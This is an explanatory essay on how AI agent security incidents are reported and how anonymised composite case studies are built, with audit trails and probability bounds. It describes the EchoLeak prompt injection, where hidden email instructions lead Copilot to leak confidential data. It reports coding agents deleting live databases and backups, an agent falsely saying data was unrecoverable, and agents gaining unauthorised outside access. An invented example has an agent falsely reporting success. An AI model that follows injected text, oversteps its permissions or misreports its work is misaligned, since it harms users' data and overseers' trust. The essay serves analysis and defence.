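# Incident reporting and composite case studies in AI agent security

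## AI agent security incidents and the accounts we have of them

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent asked to fix a program reads the files, runs commands, looks at the errors, edits the code and tries again, often without a person approving each step. People use agents to write software, compile research and make purchases. Sometimes an attacker takes over an agent, or an agent does something its user never authorised. The public learns of these failures from posts by the people affected, company statements, press reports, databases that researchers compile largely from the press, vendors' surveys and anonymised case studies. Outsiders can check few of these accounts against logs, yet much of the argument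 about agent security relies on them.

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called scaffolding, turns some of that text into commands, runs them and feeds the results back. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed events, therefore treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. Credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, determine what the agent can reach. Tools allow errors in the model's text to become harmful actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. Delegated authority means that the user lets the agent choose the steps, so a harmful command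 may run without anyone checking it first.

An agent takes in untrusted content, such as web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, as text, just as it takes in its user's instructions. A stranger can exploit this by hiding instructions in the content that redirect what the agent does, which is called prompt injection. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives the rule of thumb that any system is exposed if it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a channel through which data can leave. The rule concerns how the system is arranged, so an engineer can often remove one of the three without changing the model.

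Agent failures also take time to unfold. One input and one output may fully describe an incident in a simpler AI system. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an agent incident involves a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and exchanges with other systems. An account that gives only the last command therefore leaves out most of the cause.

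### Replit and EchoLeak

Replit sells an online platform on which a coding agent writes programs from requests in plain language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent nine days building an app with it when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025), the agent did this during a "code and action freeze" and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he was able to.

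The write-up by SaaStr, the harmed party, changes the picture in two respects. First, development work and live data shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had never imagined, and the agent had direct access to it. Second, the freeze was only a request. Lemkin repeated it many times, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit's platform could not enforce it, so the phrase "during a code freeze" wrongly suggests that the agent bypassed a technical lock. The Stack reported that the underlying language models were Anthropic's. Replit supplied the agent and the platform, and Lemkin gave the instructions.

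Both sides agree that the deletion happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable, an admission against his company's interest. That development and live data shared a database is nearly as well established, since Replit responded by separating them. The reason for the deletion is less certain. The widely quoted explanation, that the agent "panicked" on seeing empty query results, comes from text the agent generated when Lemkin questioned it, not from a log of what happened. Some of that text answered rather playful prompts. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent, on request, scored its own behaviour at 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. The agent's statement about whether the data could be recovered was false, and this was the one point Lemkin could easily test. He later told Nolan that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged it. The Stack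 added that he never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubted that "production" was the right word for an app he had built so quickly to try out the tool.

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Outlook, Word and Teams that can read a user's mail and files. Researchers at the security startup Aim Security found it in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could draw on that email, follow the instructions and send confidential material to the attacker's server. Because the employee did not have to click on anything, Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Kumar and colleagues qualify that label by pointing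 out that somebody still had to ask Copilot a question. They also place Copilot, as it behaved in this case, at the lowest of their four levels of autonomy, which makes EchoLeak a borderline case of an AI agent incident.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. A first fix followed in April, new problems surfaced in May, and Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers before Aim published on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Aim told SC Media (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*) that it had a severity score of 9.3, which counts as critical. The score rates how bad exploitation would be and doesn't show whether anyone was exploited.

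No victim of EchoLeak is known, but the sources differ in how firmly they rule one out. According to The Decoder, Microsoft said that no customers were affected; according to SC Media, it said that no one had exploited the flaw "in the wild". *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), reports the company's statement in a weaker form, that there was no *evidence* of such exploitation. All three versions rely on Microsoft, which holds the relevant records and has an interest in the answer, and by Reddy and Gujral's description a victim would have noticed nothing worse than a broken image. Kumar and colleagues (2026) knew of no documented harm to a customer, and Reddy and Gujral conclude that the private disclosure prevented harm. But their paper also presents EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and the first known use of prompt injection to cause "concrete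 data exfiltration" in a product. Although the product was real, the data was taken, as far as anyone knows, only in the researchers' own tests. Someone who reads only the paper's title could therefore count EchoLeak as a data breach, though nobody has documented one.

### Harm, near misses and the word "incident"

Kumar and colleagues classify every case in their catalogue as either *realised harm*, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence, or *demonstrated capability*, meaning that someone showed that a failure or an attack works without any real party being harmed. Replit belongs under realised harm even though Lemkin got his data back, because SaaStr temporarily lost a live database and had to deal with the disruption. EchoLeak belongs under demonstrated capability. The labels don't measure importance. The Replit deletion hit one nine-day-old app, while EchoLeak opened a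 way into the confidential files of any organisation that used Copilot normally, so a security team might reasonably worry more about EchoLeak.

Security engineers also distinguish a *vulnerability* from an *attack*. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit. An attack, in the international standard that Pustozerova and colleagues follow, is an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation. Copilot had the vulnerability until May 2025, but only Microsoft can say whether any customer was ever attacked through it.

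There is no agreed definition of *incident*. In the broad sense, it covers any event in which an agent was compromised or acted outside its authority, whether or not harm followed. A *near miss* is then an incident that could have caused harm but did not. For example, if a permission check had stopped the command Replit's agent issued, that would have been a near miss. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a narrower definition, which Ezell and colleagues quote. It requires an AI incident to lead, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or of certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". Ezell and colleagues also require harm in their own definition. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that definitions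 differ in how close an event has to come to harm, and that people can also learn from near misses.

For security purposes, the wide sense is better than the narrow one, because harm often depends on luck or on somebody else's precautions. Replit's agent would have done the same thing if there had been no backup, and the lesson about its access to live data would have been the same. The narrow sense does keep laboratory tricks out of a list of damage, and harm is often easier to establish than a breach of authority, which depends on what the user actually permitted.

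The choice affects what a database contains and what a compiler has to prove. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, justifies the label "incident" partly by "permanent data loss". SaaStr's account of the recovery shows that the loss was not permanent. The label is probably still correct, since the entry also cites disruption to the business, but a count of permanent losses based on such entries would be one too high. The volunteer-edited AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is worded more cautiously, with "reportedly" attached to nearly every claim, and records that the agent's false statement delayed the recovery. It lists five press reports, but at least three of them attribute the story to Lemkin, so they are not five independent sources.

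### With and without an attacker

Replit's agent deleted the data even though no one had attacked it and it had a legitimate user, legitimate access and clear instructions. A later case looks similar. In March 2026 the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) recorded that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had run destructive commands while Alexey Grigorev, the founder of an online learning community, was moving a website between servers. The commands removed both the live infrastructure and the backups. Like the Replit entry, this summary is AI-generated, and that entry is a reason to seek a better source before concluding that the data stayed lost.

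EchoLeak does nothing until an attacker sends an email, whereas the Replit incident involved no attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues use this difference to separate two traditions of reporting. Security reporting assumes a malicious actor, a weakness and a victim who operates the system, and it calls for details about the attacker. Safety reporting starts from harm that the system does to people outside it. The Replit case fits neither tradition well. There was no attacker to describe, but the harmed party was the user, and the remedy, tighter limits on access, is a standard security measure.

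Recent events make the division even harder to maintain. Pustozerova and colleagues mention cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. To the owner of such a system, this looks like a break-in, but no human intruder directed it. US guidance now calls serious events of this sort "control incidents", meaning significant actions by a capable agent that break the limits of its task or oversight without direction from an operator or attacker.

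Researchers have written extensively about attacks on agents, but few victims have been documented. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 finding that criminals overwhelmingly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on the model. Those studies predate most of the agents now in use, so they are more useful for explaining why few early incidents were documented than for predicting future ones.

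### What an account can be evidence of

A list of incidents does not measure risk, because it lacks a denominator: the number of agents, runs or hours of use in which the incidents could have happened. Ten deleted databases in a year would be alarming if a thousand agents had access to live databases, and close to negligible if ten million did. Without the denominator, a rising count may mean that agents fail more often, that more people use them or that more researchers are looking. The count is also skewed because, as Kumar and colleagues note, it depends on who happens to publish, and safeguards that hold are seldom reported. A count of zero does not measure risk either. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and EchoLeak has no known victims among them. But if no attacker ever tried it, the absence of victims is not evidence of how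 well Copilot's defences would have held.

Five kinds of account supply most of the evidence on agent incidents:

- A composite account merges several real events into one narrative and presents it as a single event.
- An investigation of a single named incident reconstructs what happened from logs, interviews or other records.
- A registry is a structured list of incidents that someone compiles under stated rules, usually from public sources.
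- A survey asks organisations what has happened to them.
- A laboratory reconstruction rebuilds a reported failure and runs agents through it under controlled conditions.

An account of a security incident can provide evidence about mechanism, frequency and impact, but good evidence on one does not guarantee evidence on the others. The mechanism of EchoLeak is known almost step by step because the people who described the attack had built it, but the attack had no known impact. In the Replit incident, the impact is reasonably clear and the mechanism only partly clear. Neither case shows how often its kind of failure occurs.

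The gap in the Replit case is common. Ezell and colleagues observe that public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and public information, so they usually lack the sensitive material that would explain a failure, such as the agent's activity logs or its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Companies have reasons to withhold that material, including customers' privacy and their own reputation. Removing names or blending several events into one account lets them publish something anyway, but it also removes the kind of detail a reader would need to recognise that three different sources describe Lemkin's database and that one of them gets the outcome wrong.

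## How composite accounts are built

Publishers use the label "case study" for three things. A *de-identified case* is an account of one real event with names and identifying details removed or changed. A *composite account* merges several real events into one. An *invented scenario* is a plausible story based on no specific real event.

The Replit incident can illustrate all three. A journalist who retold it as the story of an unnamed retailer and changed the number of lost records would produce a de-identified case. If the journalist gave that retailer both Lemkin's deleted database and the deleted backups from Grigorev's website, the story would be a composite. A trainer who had heard of neither incident but made up a similar story to warn new staff about coding agents would produce an invented scenario.

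A reader could not tell these types of account apart from the text alone, because each would have a company, an agent, a mistake and a lesson. They differ in how many real events they draw on, which only the author knows. The types also overlap, since a de-identified case may contain invented dialogue, and a composite may have altered places and sums of money as well as merged events. A publisher therefore has to state both how many events went into an account and what the author altered.

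Interview researchers have written about these choices in more detail than security firms have. In *Methodologies for Lifespan Writing Research*, Sanders, Donovan and colleagues (2024) describe a composite narrative as several stories combined into one, which brings out patterns in a group's experience and gives the participants anonymity. These two aims conflict because an author needs similar sources to bring out a pattern but can hide sources more easily when their recognisable details differ.

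### Why organisations anonymise

A company that describes its own security failure gives out information that others may use against it. The *Data breach digest* (2016), a collection of stories by the investigation unit of the telecommunications company Verizon, mentions business interruption, damage to reputation, lawsuits and regulatory action among the losses that breached companies face. An account of an agent that leaked customers' files would interest a customer's lawyer as much as it would another security team, because it would show what the agent could access and who had allowed that access.

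Firms that investigate break-ins for clients have a further reason to hide names. Clients hired Verizon's RISK Team to investigate more than 500 incidents in over 40 countries in 2015, and few would have done so if the team might name them in public. Such firms are also well placed to write composites because they have hundreds of incidents to draw on, while a victim usually has one. They have a commercial interest in these accounts as well. The RISK Team's stories advertise its service, since they typically start with a client in trouble calling the team and end with the team's recommendations.

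A fuller account often exists, but fewer people can read it. After a breach of payment card data, for example, a merchant may have to hire an investigator approved by the card industry. The merchant must then give the investigator's final report to its bank and the affected card companies. The public sees, at most, a version with the identifying details changed.

Changing a source's name is often not enough to protect them. In *The use of composite narratives to present interview findings* (2019), the sociologist Rebecca Willis, who interviewed British politicians, explains that a reader can identify a Member of Parliament from their party, constituency, stated opinions, voting record or some combination of these. Removing or altering these details would have taken away the context that made the interviews worth reading. Willis instead combined several interviews, which let her keep many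 of the details without tying them to the person they would have identified.

### Willis's four rules

In 2016 Willis interviewed fourteen current and former MPs, on condition of anonymity, about their working lives and then about climate change. She tried several ways of grouping the transcripts and kept the one she thought best conveyed the range of views. She then condensed each group into a story of 500 to 600 words about one fictional person.

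"David" combines three MPs who were new to parliament and spoke out on climate change although colleagues thought them odd. "Jonathan" combines three others, one Labour and two Conservative, who worried about being too vocal. Four members with more experience, who thought mainly about tactics, became "Paul". The last four, who had all served in government, became "Stephanie". Each interview went into exactly one composite.

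Willis followed four rules:

1. Each composite rests on a stated set of three to five interview transcripts.
2. Every quotation comes word for word from one of those transcripts.
3. Every other detail, such as where the interview took place or how the conversation developed, also comes from one of them.
4. The author adds no judgement of her own and does not guess at anyone's motives or feelings.

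The fourth rule governs small choices of wording. An MP told Willis that his outspokenness had kept him from being promoted. She therefore writes that David "feels that his commitment has come at a price", and does not present the MP's explanation as fact. One of the academics who reviewed her work suggested instead that the man was not very talented. An author who applied the same rule to the Replit incident would write that the agent produced text describing itself as having panicked, not that it panicked.

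Willis set out the full rules only after those reviewers, who broadly liked the idea of composites, all asked exactly how she had made hers. She had found few precedents, and in those it was unclear how the original material had become the finished story. The therapist Susie Orbach, for instance, drew on her clinical experience to invent seven patients for a book, aiming for "emotional truth" rather than a faithful record. Readers have to trust the judgement of both writers, but Willis's readers know what she allowed herself to do.

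Willis made one exception, which departs slightly from the third rule. Her groups mixed men and women, but she gave each composite a single gender so that the story would read naturally. A woman's words may therefore be attributed to "David". The composites' genders roughly matched the House of Commons, which was 71 per cent male. Willis discloses the choice, so readers know not to draw conclusions from a composite's gender.

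The rules control the parts of a composite but let the author choose among them. Willis points out that she could have collected every expression of doubt from the fourteen interviews and built a timid, overwhelmed new MP. That character would have been false even with genuine quotations, because everyone she met was fairly self-assured. She avoided this by relying on her knowledge of the people and of parliament, where she had worked with politicians for years. An author with ten agent incidents could make a similar mistake by combining the most careless decision from each into a company more negligent than any of the ten.

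### Johnston's six steps and the audit trail

Willis explained her rules but did not show, phrase by phrase, where each part of a story came from. The education researcher Olivia Johnston provided that detail for her own stories. In *Student voices that resonate*, Johnston, Wildy and Shand (2021) turned interviews with 25 Australian school students into 24 short first-person narratives about how teachers' expectations affected them. They wrote one narrative for each finding, so they drew on every interview several times. If a security firm did this with incidents, a reader who counted the stories would count some events more than once.

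For the narrative "Feeling smart", Johnston began with 48 quotations from 13 students. She chose one student's detailed description of a lesson as the "narrative thread", the storyline that holds the rest together, and trimmed it. She then added phrases from other students and numbered each phrase so that a reader could trace it to a speaker. This kind of numbering is an *audit trail*, a record that links each detail of a published account to its source.

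Johnston (2024), in *Constructing Composite Narratives*, later expanded the procedure into a guide with six steps:

1. Develop a storyline for the first half of the narrative.
2. Build up the first half.
3. Develop a storyline for the second half.
4. Build up the second half.
5. Edit and structure the whole.
6. Give it a meaningful title.

The author can use the two halves to contrast experiences. In "Feeling smart", one half is about gaining confidence and the other about losing it. The book gives an example of an audit trail for every step, including the choice of title, which matters because readers learn from the title what to take from the story. Johnston expects other researchers to adapt the steps rather than treat them as prescriptive.

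The published trail for "Feeling smart" is detailed enough to show changes that readers couldn't detect from the finished story alone. In the story, a teacher tells the class that the work is going to be "tricky and new". In the trail, a student called Erin uses those words to describe the work, so the editing turned a student's opinion into a teacher's announcement. Elsewhere, the storyline's original answer to a teacher's question is the single word "location". The final version adds a reason, about trade and resources, that has no source in the printed trail. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge making "slight additions and changes" for readability, and these do little damage in a story about classroom confidence. In an account of an agent incident, the same kind of edit could attribute an operator's decision to the agent, when who made that decision might be the point in dispute.

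### Verizon's Data Breach Digest

The best-known collection of stories in this section comes from conventional computer security and predates AI agents. In 2016 Verizon's RISK Team published eighteen "scenarios", all of which it said came from real investigations. The team admitted to "some creative license" and said its changes included, but were not limited to, names, locations, the number of records stolen and the amount of money lost. Readers therefore cannot assume that any other detail is accurate.

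Verizon chose twelve of the scenarios because they were common and six because they were "lethal". A scenario counted as lethal if it met at least two of three criteria: difficulty of detection or containment, sophistication, and potential damage. The team borrowed the split between common and lethal from the US Army, whose units prepare for the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. It left out its category of miscellaneous errors, commenting "mistakes, boring", and left it out again the following year because errors involve no malicious actor. A digest of agent incidents that followed the same policy would probably omit the Replit deletion, which involved no attacker.

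Verizon describes an attack on a water supplier it calls the Kemuri Water Company. Attackers broke in through the website where customers paid their bills and reached an old computer that also controlled valves and water flow. They took more than 2.5 million customer records and, at least twice, changed the amount of chemicals going into the water. Alarms enabled the company to reverse the changes quickly.

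Above each story Verizon printed an "Attack-Defend Card" with facts about the attackers, their methods, the industries affected and how often such attacks occur. The team drew these facts from three years of its casework, coded in VERIS, a set of fixed categories for describing incidents. Each card describes a whole class of attacks, so its details can differ from those of the story beneath it. Kemuri's card covers attacks by activists. It lists the information, public and financial sectors as targets but not utilities, which Verizon counts separately. It lists ideology as the motive, whereas the Kemuri investigators found no clear motive. Its frequency figure of 3 per cent refers to attacks by activists in Verizon's casework, not to how often anyone tampers with drinking water. Similarly, the card for digital extortion lists finance and the public sector, but the victim in the story makes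 and sells consumer goods.

It is harder to tell whether the stories are composites, partly because Verizon uses "scenario" in two senses. In one passage, twelve scenarios account for over 60 per cent of its investigations, so a scenario must be a type of attack. In another, the scenarios are "examples of specific incidents". The company's announcement is also confusing, because it says that twelve of the "cases" represented more than 60 per cent of the 1,175 cases Verizon had investigated over three years. These twelve must be types of attack, since together they cover about 700 investigations, an average of nearly 60 each. One story then illustrates each type.

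Statements by Verizon's staff suggest that each story is based on a single event. Dark Reading's *Pirates, Ships, And A Hacked CMS* (2016) reports that a story about pirates who used stolen shipping records to find valuable cargo was based on a real case. Marc Spitler, a senior manager at Verizon, told the publication that the water story also involved a real operator of critical infrastructure, although he had not been privy to that case. Nobody at Verizon is on record as saying that the team merged several victims. The stories are therefore best read as altered single cases with statistics about a class of attacks added. However, "creative license" could include borrowed details, and Verizon published no audit trail that would rule them out.

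The spoken and printed versions of the Kemuri story differ. In CIO's *RSA* (2016), a report from the security conference of that name, Bryan Sartin, the RISK Team's director, describes attackers who connected fresh water and sewage lines and released chlorine up to dangerous levels. The printed version does not mention sewage or name the chemicals. Outsiders cannot tell whether Verizon toned it down to protect its client or the story was exaggerated in retelling.

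Journalists handled this uncertainty differently. eWeek's *Hackers Helping Pirates Rob Ships Among Incidents Verizon's Tracking* called the digest a collection of anecdotes that Verizon claimed were all true. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Alter Water Treatment Systems in Utility Hack* (2016) reported the Kemuri attack as fact, on Verizon's authority. Spitler told Dark Reading that the digest was "more of a popcorn piece" than a report on trends.

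The second edition, the *Data Breach Digest* (2017), moved further from the case files. It carried the same disclaimer and had sixteen scenarios, ten common and six lethal. Seven came from the first edition but had entirely new stories, which confirms that a scenario's name refers to a type of attack. Verizon also gave each story a different narrator, six from its own team and ten from the victim organisations, including a chief information officer, a lawyer and a human resources manager. When the lawyer narrates, a reader cannot know whether the reasoning comes from an interview or from Verizon's writers. Willis's fourth rule would have required a source for that reasoning.

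### Case collections for AI agents

Accounts of AI agent incidents that explain how events were merged or altered are hard to find, perhaps because few organisations yet have the several similar incidents that merging requires. Most collections either list publicly disclosed events or mix real events with invented ones. Collections of the first kind, such as the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, have no need to disguise anyone.

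*Incident case studies*, an online collection about the security of AI agents, openly mixes "real-world and plausible hypothetical" cases. Each case follows the same template, which ends with the level of evidence. In the collection's example, an agent with access to files and the internet sends cloud passwords to an outsider. The evidence field classifies the case as hypothetical but supported by public incident reports and research. That is more information than Verizon provided for any single story, and a careful reader will not mistake the example for a real breach.

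The label is easy to leave out when copying the entry, though, because it comes at the bottom, after a past-tense field headed "What happened" and another that gives the impact as "cloud account compromise". Anyone who copies only those two fields into a presentation makes a hypothetical case look like a real incident. The entry also does not name the reports that support it, and it links only to the collection's own guidance pages. Adding "hypothetical" to the title and naming the reports would solve both problems.

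The template also has no field for the number of real events behind a case or for what the author changed. A composite would have to be entered as either real or hypothetical, and neither label would be accurate.

### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented, including the three source incidents. It follows Willis's rules and uses an audit trail like Johnston's.

- **Incident A.** An insurer asks a coding agent to delete old test files. The agent's access key also opens the live storage, and the agent deletes 40,000 current claim documents as well. An engineer had approved the command without noticing where it pointed. Staff see the mistake within minutes and restore the documents from a backup in five hours.
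- **Incident B.** A furniture retailer asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. A week earlier, the team had switched off the step in which a person approves each command. The agent deletes 900 genuine records. Staff find out the next morning, when a customer phones about a missing order.
- **Incident C.** A ferry company asks an agent to remove expired timetables. The agent removes the current timetable too and reports that the job has succeeded. Departure boards in every port go blank on a Saturday in August, and a local newspaper prints a photograph of the queues.

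An author might merge them as follows:

> A company asked a coding agent to delete old test files. A week earlier, the team had turned off human approval for each command. The agent's access key also gave it access to live storage, and the agent deleted current files along with the old ones. It then reported that the job had succeeded. Staff found out the next morning, when a customer phoned about a missing order. They restored the files from a backup in five hours.

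The audit trail links each detail to an incident and to the kind of record that supports it.

| Detail in the composite | Incident | Record | What the author changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | A, B, C | Client files | Left out the industry |
| Request to delete old test files | A | Work ticket | Nothing |
| Approval step switched off a week earlier | B | Settings log | Joined it to A's deletion |
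| Access key that also opened live storage | A | Access settings | Nothing |
| Deletion of current files | A | Command log | Replaced "claim documents" with "files" and left out the number |
| Agent's report of success | C | Agent's final message | Joined it to A's deletion |
| Customer's call the next morning | B | Call note | Joined it to A's deletion |
| Restoration in five hours | A | Backup log | Nothing |

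Mixing incidents protects a company that could be identified only by a combination of details. Suppose the author had published incident A alone, as a de-identified case, in a country with 500 insurers. If one insurer in ten had an outage that month, and one in ten of those outages lasted about five hours, only five companies would match the description. The composite still contains the five hours, but it no longer mentions insurance, and the call about a missing order suggests a shop. Someone searching for the company does not know which details belong together.

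Publishing the full table would undo much of this protection. A reader who sees that the test files, the access key and the five hours all come from incident A can separate that incident from the others. The publisher could instead print only the first and last columns and show the complete trail, in confidence, to an independent reviewer. The public would then learn what the author altered, and someone outside the company would have checked that the sources exist.

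The table also shows a fault that Willis's rules do not prevent. Each detail is true of at least one of the three companies, but the composite suggests that the files were lost because nobody had to approve the deletion. An engineer at the insurer that lost the files did approve it. A reader would also assume that the files were missing overnight and for five more hours, which happened at none of the companies. An author can avoid such errors by taking details that depend on each other, such as a failure and its cause, from the same incident.

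The composite leaves out the blank departure boards, the most memorable fact in the three incidents, because mixing the incidents would not have hidden which company was involved. Anyone who searched for ferry ports with blank boards in August would find the newspaper photograph, whatever false details the rest of the story contained. The ferry company might be worse off than if the author had told its story alone, because readers would also blame it for the approval step that the furniture retailer had switched off. The author can omit the boards, describe them only as a fault in a public service, or ask the ferry company for permission to include them.

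Verizon's changes to names and places have the same limit. Spitler said his colleagues did not deal with attacks like the one on the water supplier every day, and the rarer an attack is, the fewer companies a reader has to consider to identify the victim. In the other story, pirates boarded ships, went straight to particular containers and left with the valuables. Changing the shipping company's name would not have hidden it from anyone who had already heard about those raids.

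## What a composite account can and cannot show

A composite that protects its sources still has to leave its readers with true beliefs. Someone who reads the composite about the deleted test files can reasonably conclude that an agent somewhere has reported success after doing damage, but not that one company went through everything in the story, because none of the three companies behind it did. *The use of composite narratives to present interview findings* records that an academic who reviewed Willis's work on MPs asked how she had compiled her composites and "what we can deduce from them". Her four rules explain how she compiled them. What a reader can deduce depends on whether the conclusion concerns a single step, a whole sequence, a probability or a loss.

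### Steps, sequences and decisions

If an author takes every detail of a composite from a source, the composite shows at least that each step happened to someone. A team that had never considered that an agent might report success on a botched job then has a reason to check its own agents' reports against the logs.

Readers have to take a composite account on trust, and secrecy is normal in computer security. In *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis*, Spring and Illari (2018) examined the guidance available to people who investigate security incidents. They used published standards rather than first-hand accounts, partly because non-disclosure agreements and similar customs would have made it impossible to evaluate selection bias or "outright deception" in such accounts. They found plenty of advice on carrying out particular tasks but little on generalising from the results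 or reporting them convincingly.

Publishers do not always describe their own changes consistently. The 2016 *Data breach digest* gave an open-ended list of altered details, but Verizon claimed in its announcement that everything not on the list had come "straight from Verizon's case files". The digest's weaker statement is the safer one to rely on, since it is printed with the stories.

A composite also puts its steps in an order and implies that one led to the next. In the worked example, the link between the access key and the deletion is real, but the author added the link from the switched-off approval step to the deletion, and no source supports it. An engineer could still sensibly check for the same weakness at work.

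Stories are good at conveying what responders had to decide and what they knew at the time. Verizon built the second *Data breach digest* around such moments. In an example from the first edition, a maker of construction equipment saw a foreign competitor launch what looked like a copy of its newest model. The investigators asked who had worked on the design and interviewed the chief engineer. He was looking for another job and had been exchanging emails with a recruiter he had met on LinkedIn. The recruiter was fake, and a job description attached to one of the emails had installed malicious software on his computer. Other investigators can learn from this that an interview may show them which computer to examine, and that lesson doesn't depend on the company's name or product. It would hold in a composite only if everything the investigators knew when they chose to interview him came from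 the same case. If an author added an obvious warning in the firewall logs from another break-in, the investigators' decision to start with interviews would look foolish.

### The probability of a merged chain

The whole chain of steps in a composite has occurred only if at least one source incident contained all of it. The author can check the incident files for this, but readers can't, and they will probably learn at most how common each step was. They can still use those figures to work out a range for how common the whole chain was.

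Suppose a firm has investigated 1,000 agent incidents. In 300 of them someone had switched off human approval, in 200 the agent held an access key that opened more than it needed, and in 400 the agent wrongly reported success. The firm publishes a composite account with all three steps. At most 200 incidents can have included the full chain, because only 200 involved an over-broad key. The number is 200 if all of those incidents also had the other two steps, and zero if, say, none of them had human approval switched off. The chain may therefore have occurred in anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of the incidents.

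For *n* steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is:

> max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(whole chain) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The upper limit on the share of incidents that contain every step is the probability of the rarest step. The lower limit depends on how many incidents could lack at least one step. A share of 1 − p₁ lacks the first step, 1 − p₂ lacks the second, and so on, so the share that lacks at least one can't exceed the sum of these, n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). The remaining incidents contain every step, and their share is at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1). In the example, this is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 − 2 = −1.1. A probability can't be negative, so the lower limit is zero.

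Multiplying the three figures instead gives 2.4 per cent, or 24 incidents, which is correct if the steps are independent, meaning that the presence of some makes the others neither more nor less likely. There is little reason to expect this. The true number could be above 24, since a team in a hurry may both switch off approval and hand out a key with broad permissions. It could also be lower if cautious teams keep approval on because the key is so powerful.

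| Share of incidents with each step | Lowest possible share with the whole chain | Share if the steps are independent | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 20%, 40% | 0% | 2.4% | 20% |
| 90%, 80%, 85% | 55% | 61.2% | 80% |
| Eight steps, 85% each | 0% | 27.2% | 85% |

When a few steps are all very common, as in the middle row, many of the firm's incidents must contain the whole chain. But this guarantee disappears quickly as the author adds steps. With eight steps, the average step has to appear in more than 87.5 per cent of incidents to guarantee that even one incident contains them all.

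The rule ignores the order of the steps. If the team switched off approval *after* the deletion, the incident contains that step but not the sequence in the story, so only the upper limit holds for the sequence. The percentages also cover only incidents the firm investigated, so they don't measure how often agents fail.

The firm could settle this by publishing how many of its incidents contained the whole chain. Even a count of those that combined two of the steps would help. If only 50 of the 1,000 incidents had both switched-off approval and an over-broad key, the full chain can't have occurred in more than 5 per cent of them.

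None of the three incidents behind the worked composite contained the whole sequence. This does not prove that the sequence never happens, but it means the composite is a hypothesis, built from real events, about what could happen.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Few readers will do this arithmetic, and intuition tends to mislead them. The simplest form of the upper limit is that the probability of two things both being true can't exceed the probability of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* and point out that it holds whether or not the two are independent. They also show how readily people break it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

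Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The great majority ranked the longer statement as more probable, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Training in statistics did not prevent the error, which appeared among undergraduates with no background in the subject, graduate students who had taken at least one course, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones. In all twelve comparisons, which covered these three groups and included a similar problem about a man called Bill, participants on average ranked the combined statement above its less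 likely part.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance. When they asked 88 other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85 per cent ranked "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" next and "bank teller" last. That is a reasonable ranking of resemblance. Specific things can also be easier to think of than general ones. When students had a minute to list seven-letter words of a given form, they produced an average of 6.4 ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

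Composites encourage both mistakes because their writers choose details that fit together. "An agent deleted a company's live files" covers more events than "an agent deleted a company's live files a week after the team had switched off approval and given it too powerful a key", so the longer version cannot be likelier. It may well seem likelier, though, because it includes an explanation. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum post about this research, makes the same point about predictions and invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds.

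Detail counts in favour of an account that somebody can check, because a false detail may be discovered. If a witness gives the time, the command and the file names, an investigator can compare them with the logs. Nobody can check a whole composite this way, because there is no single set of logs that it should match.

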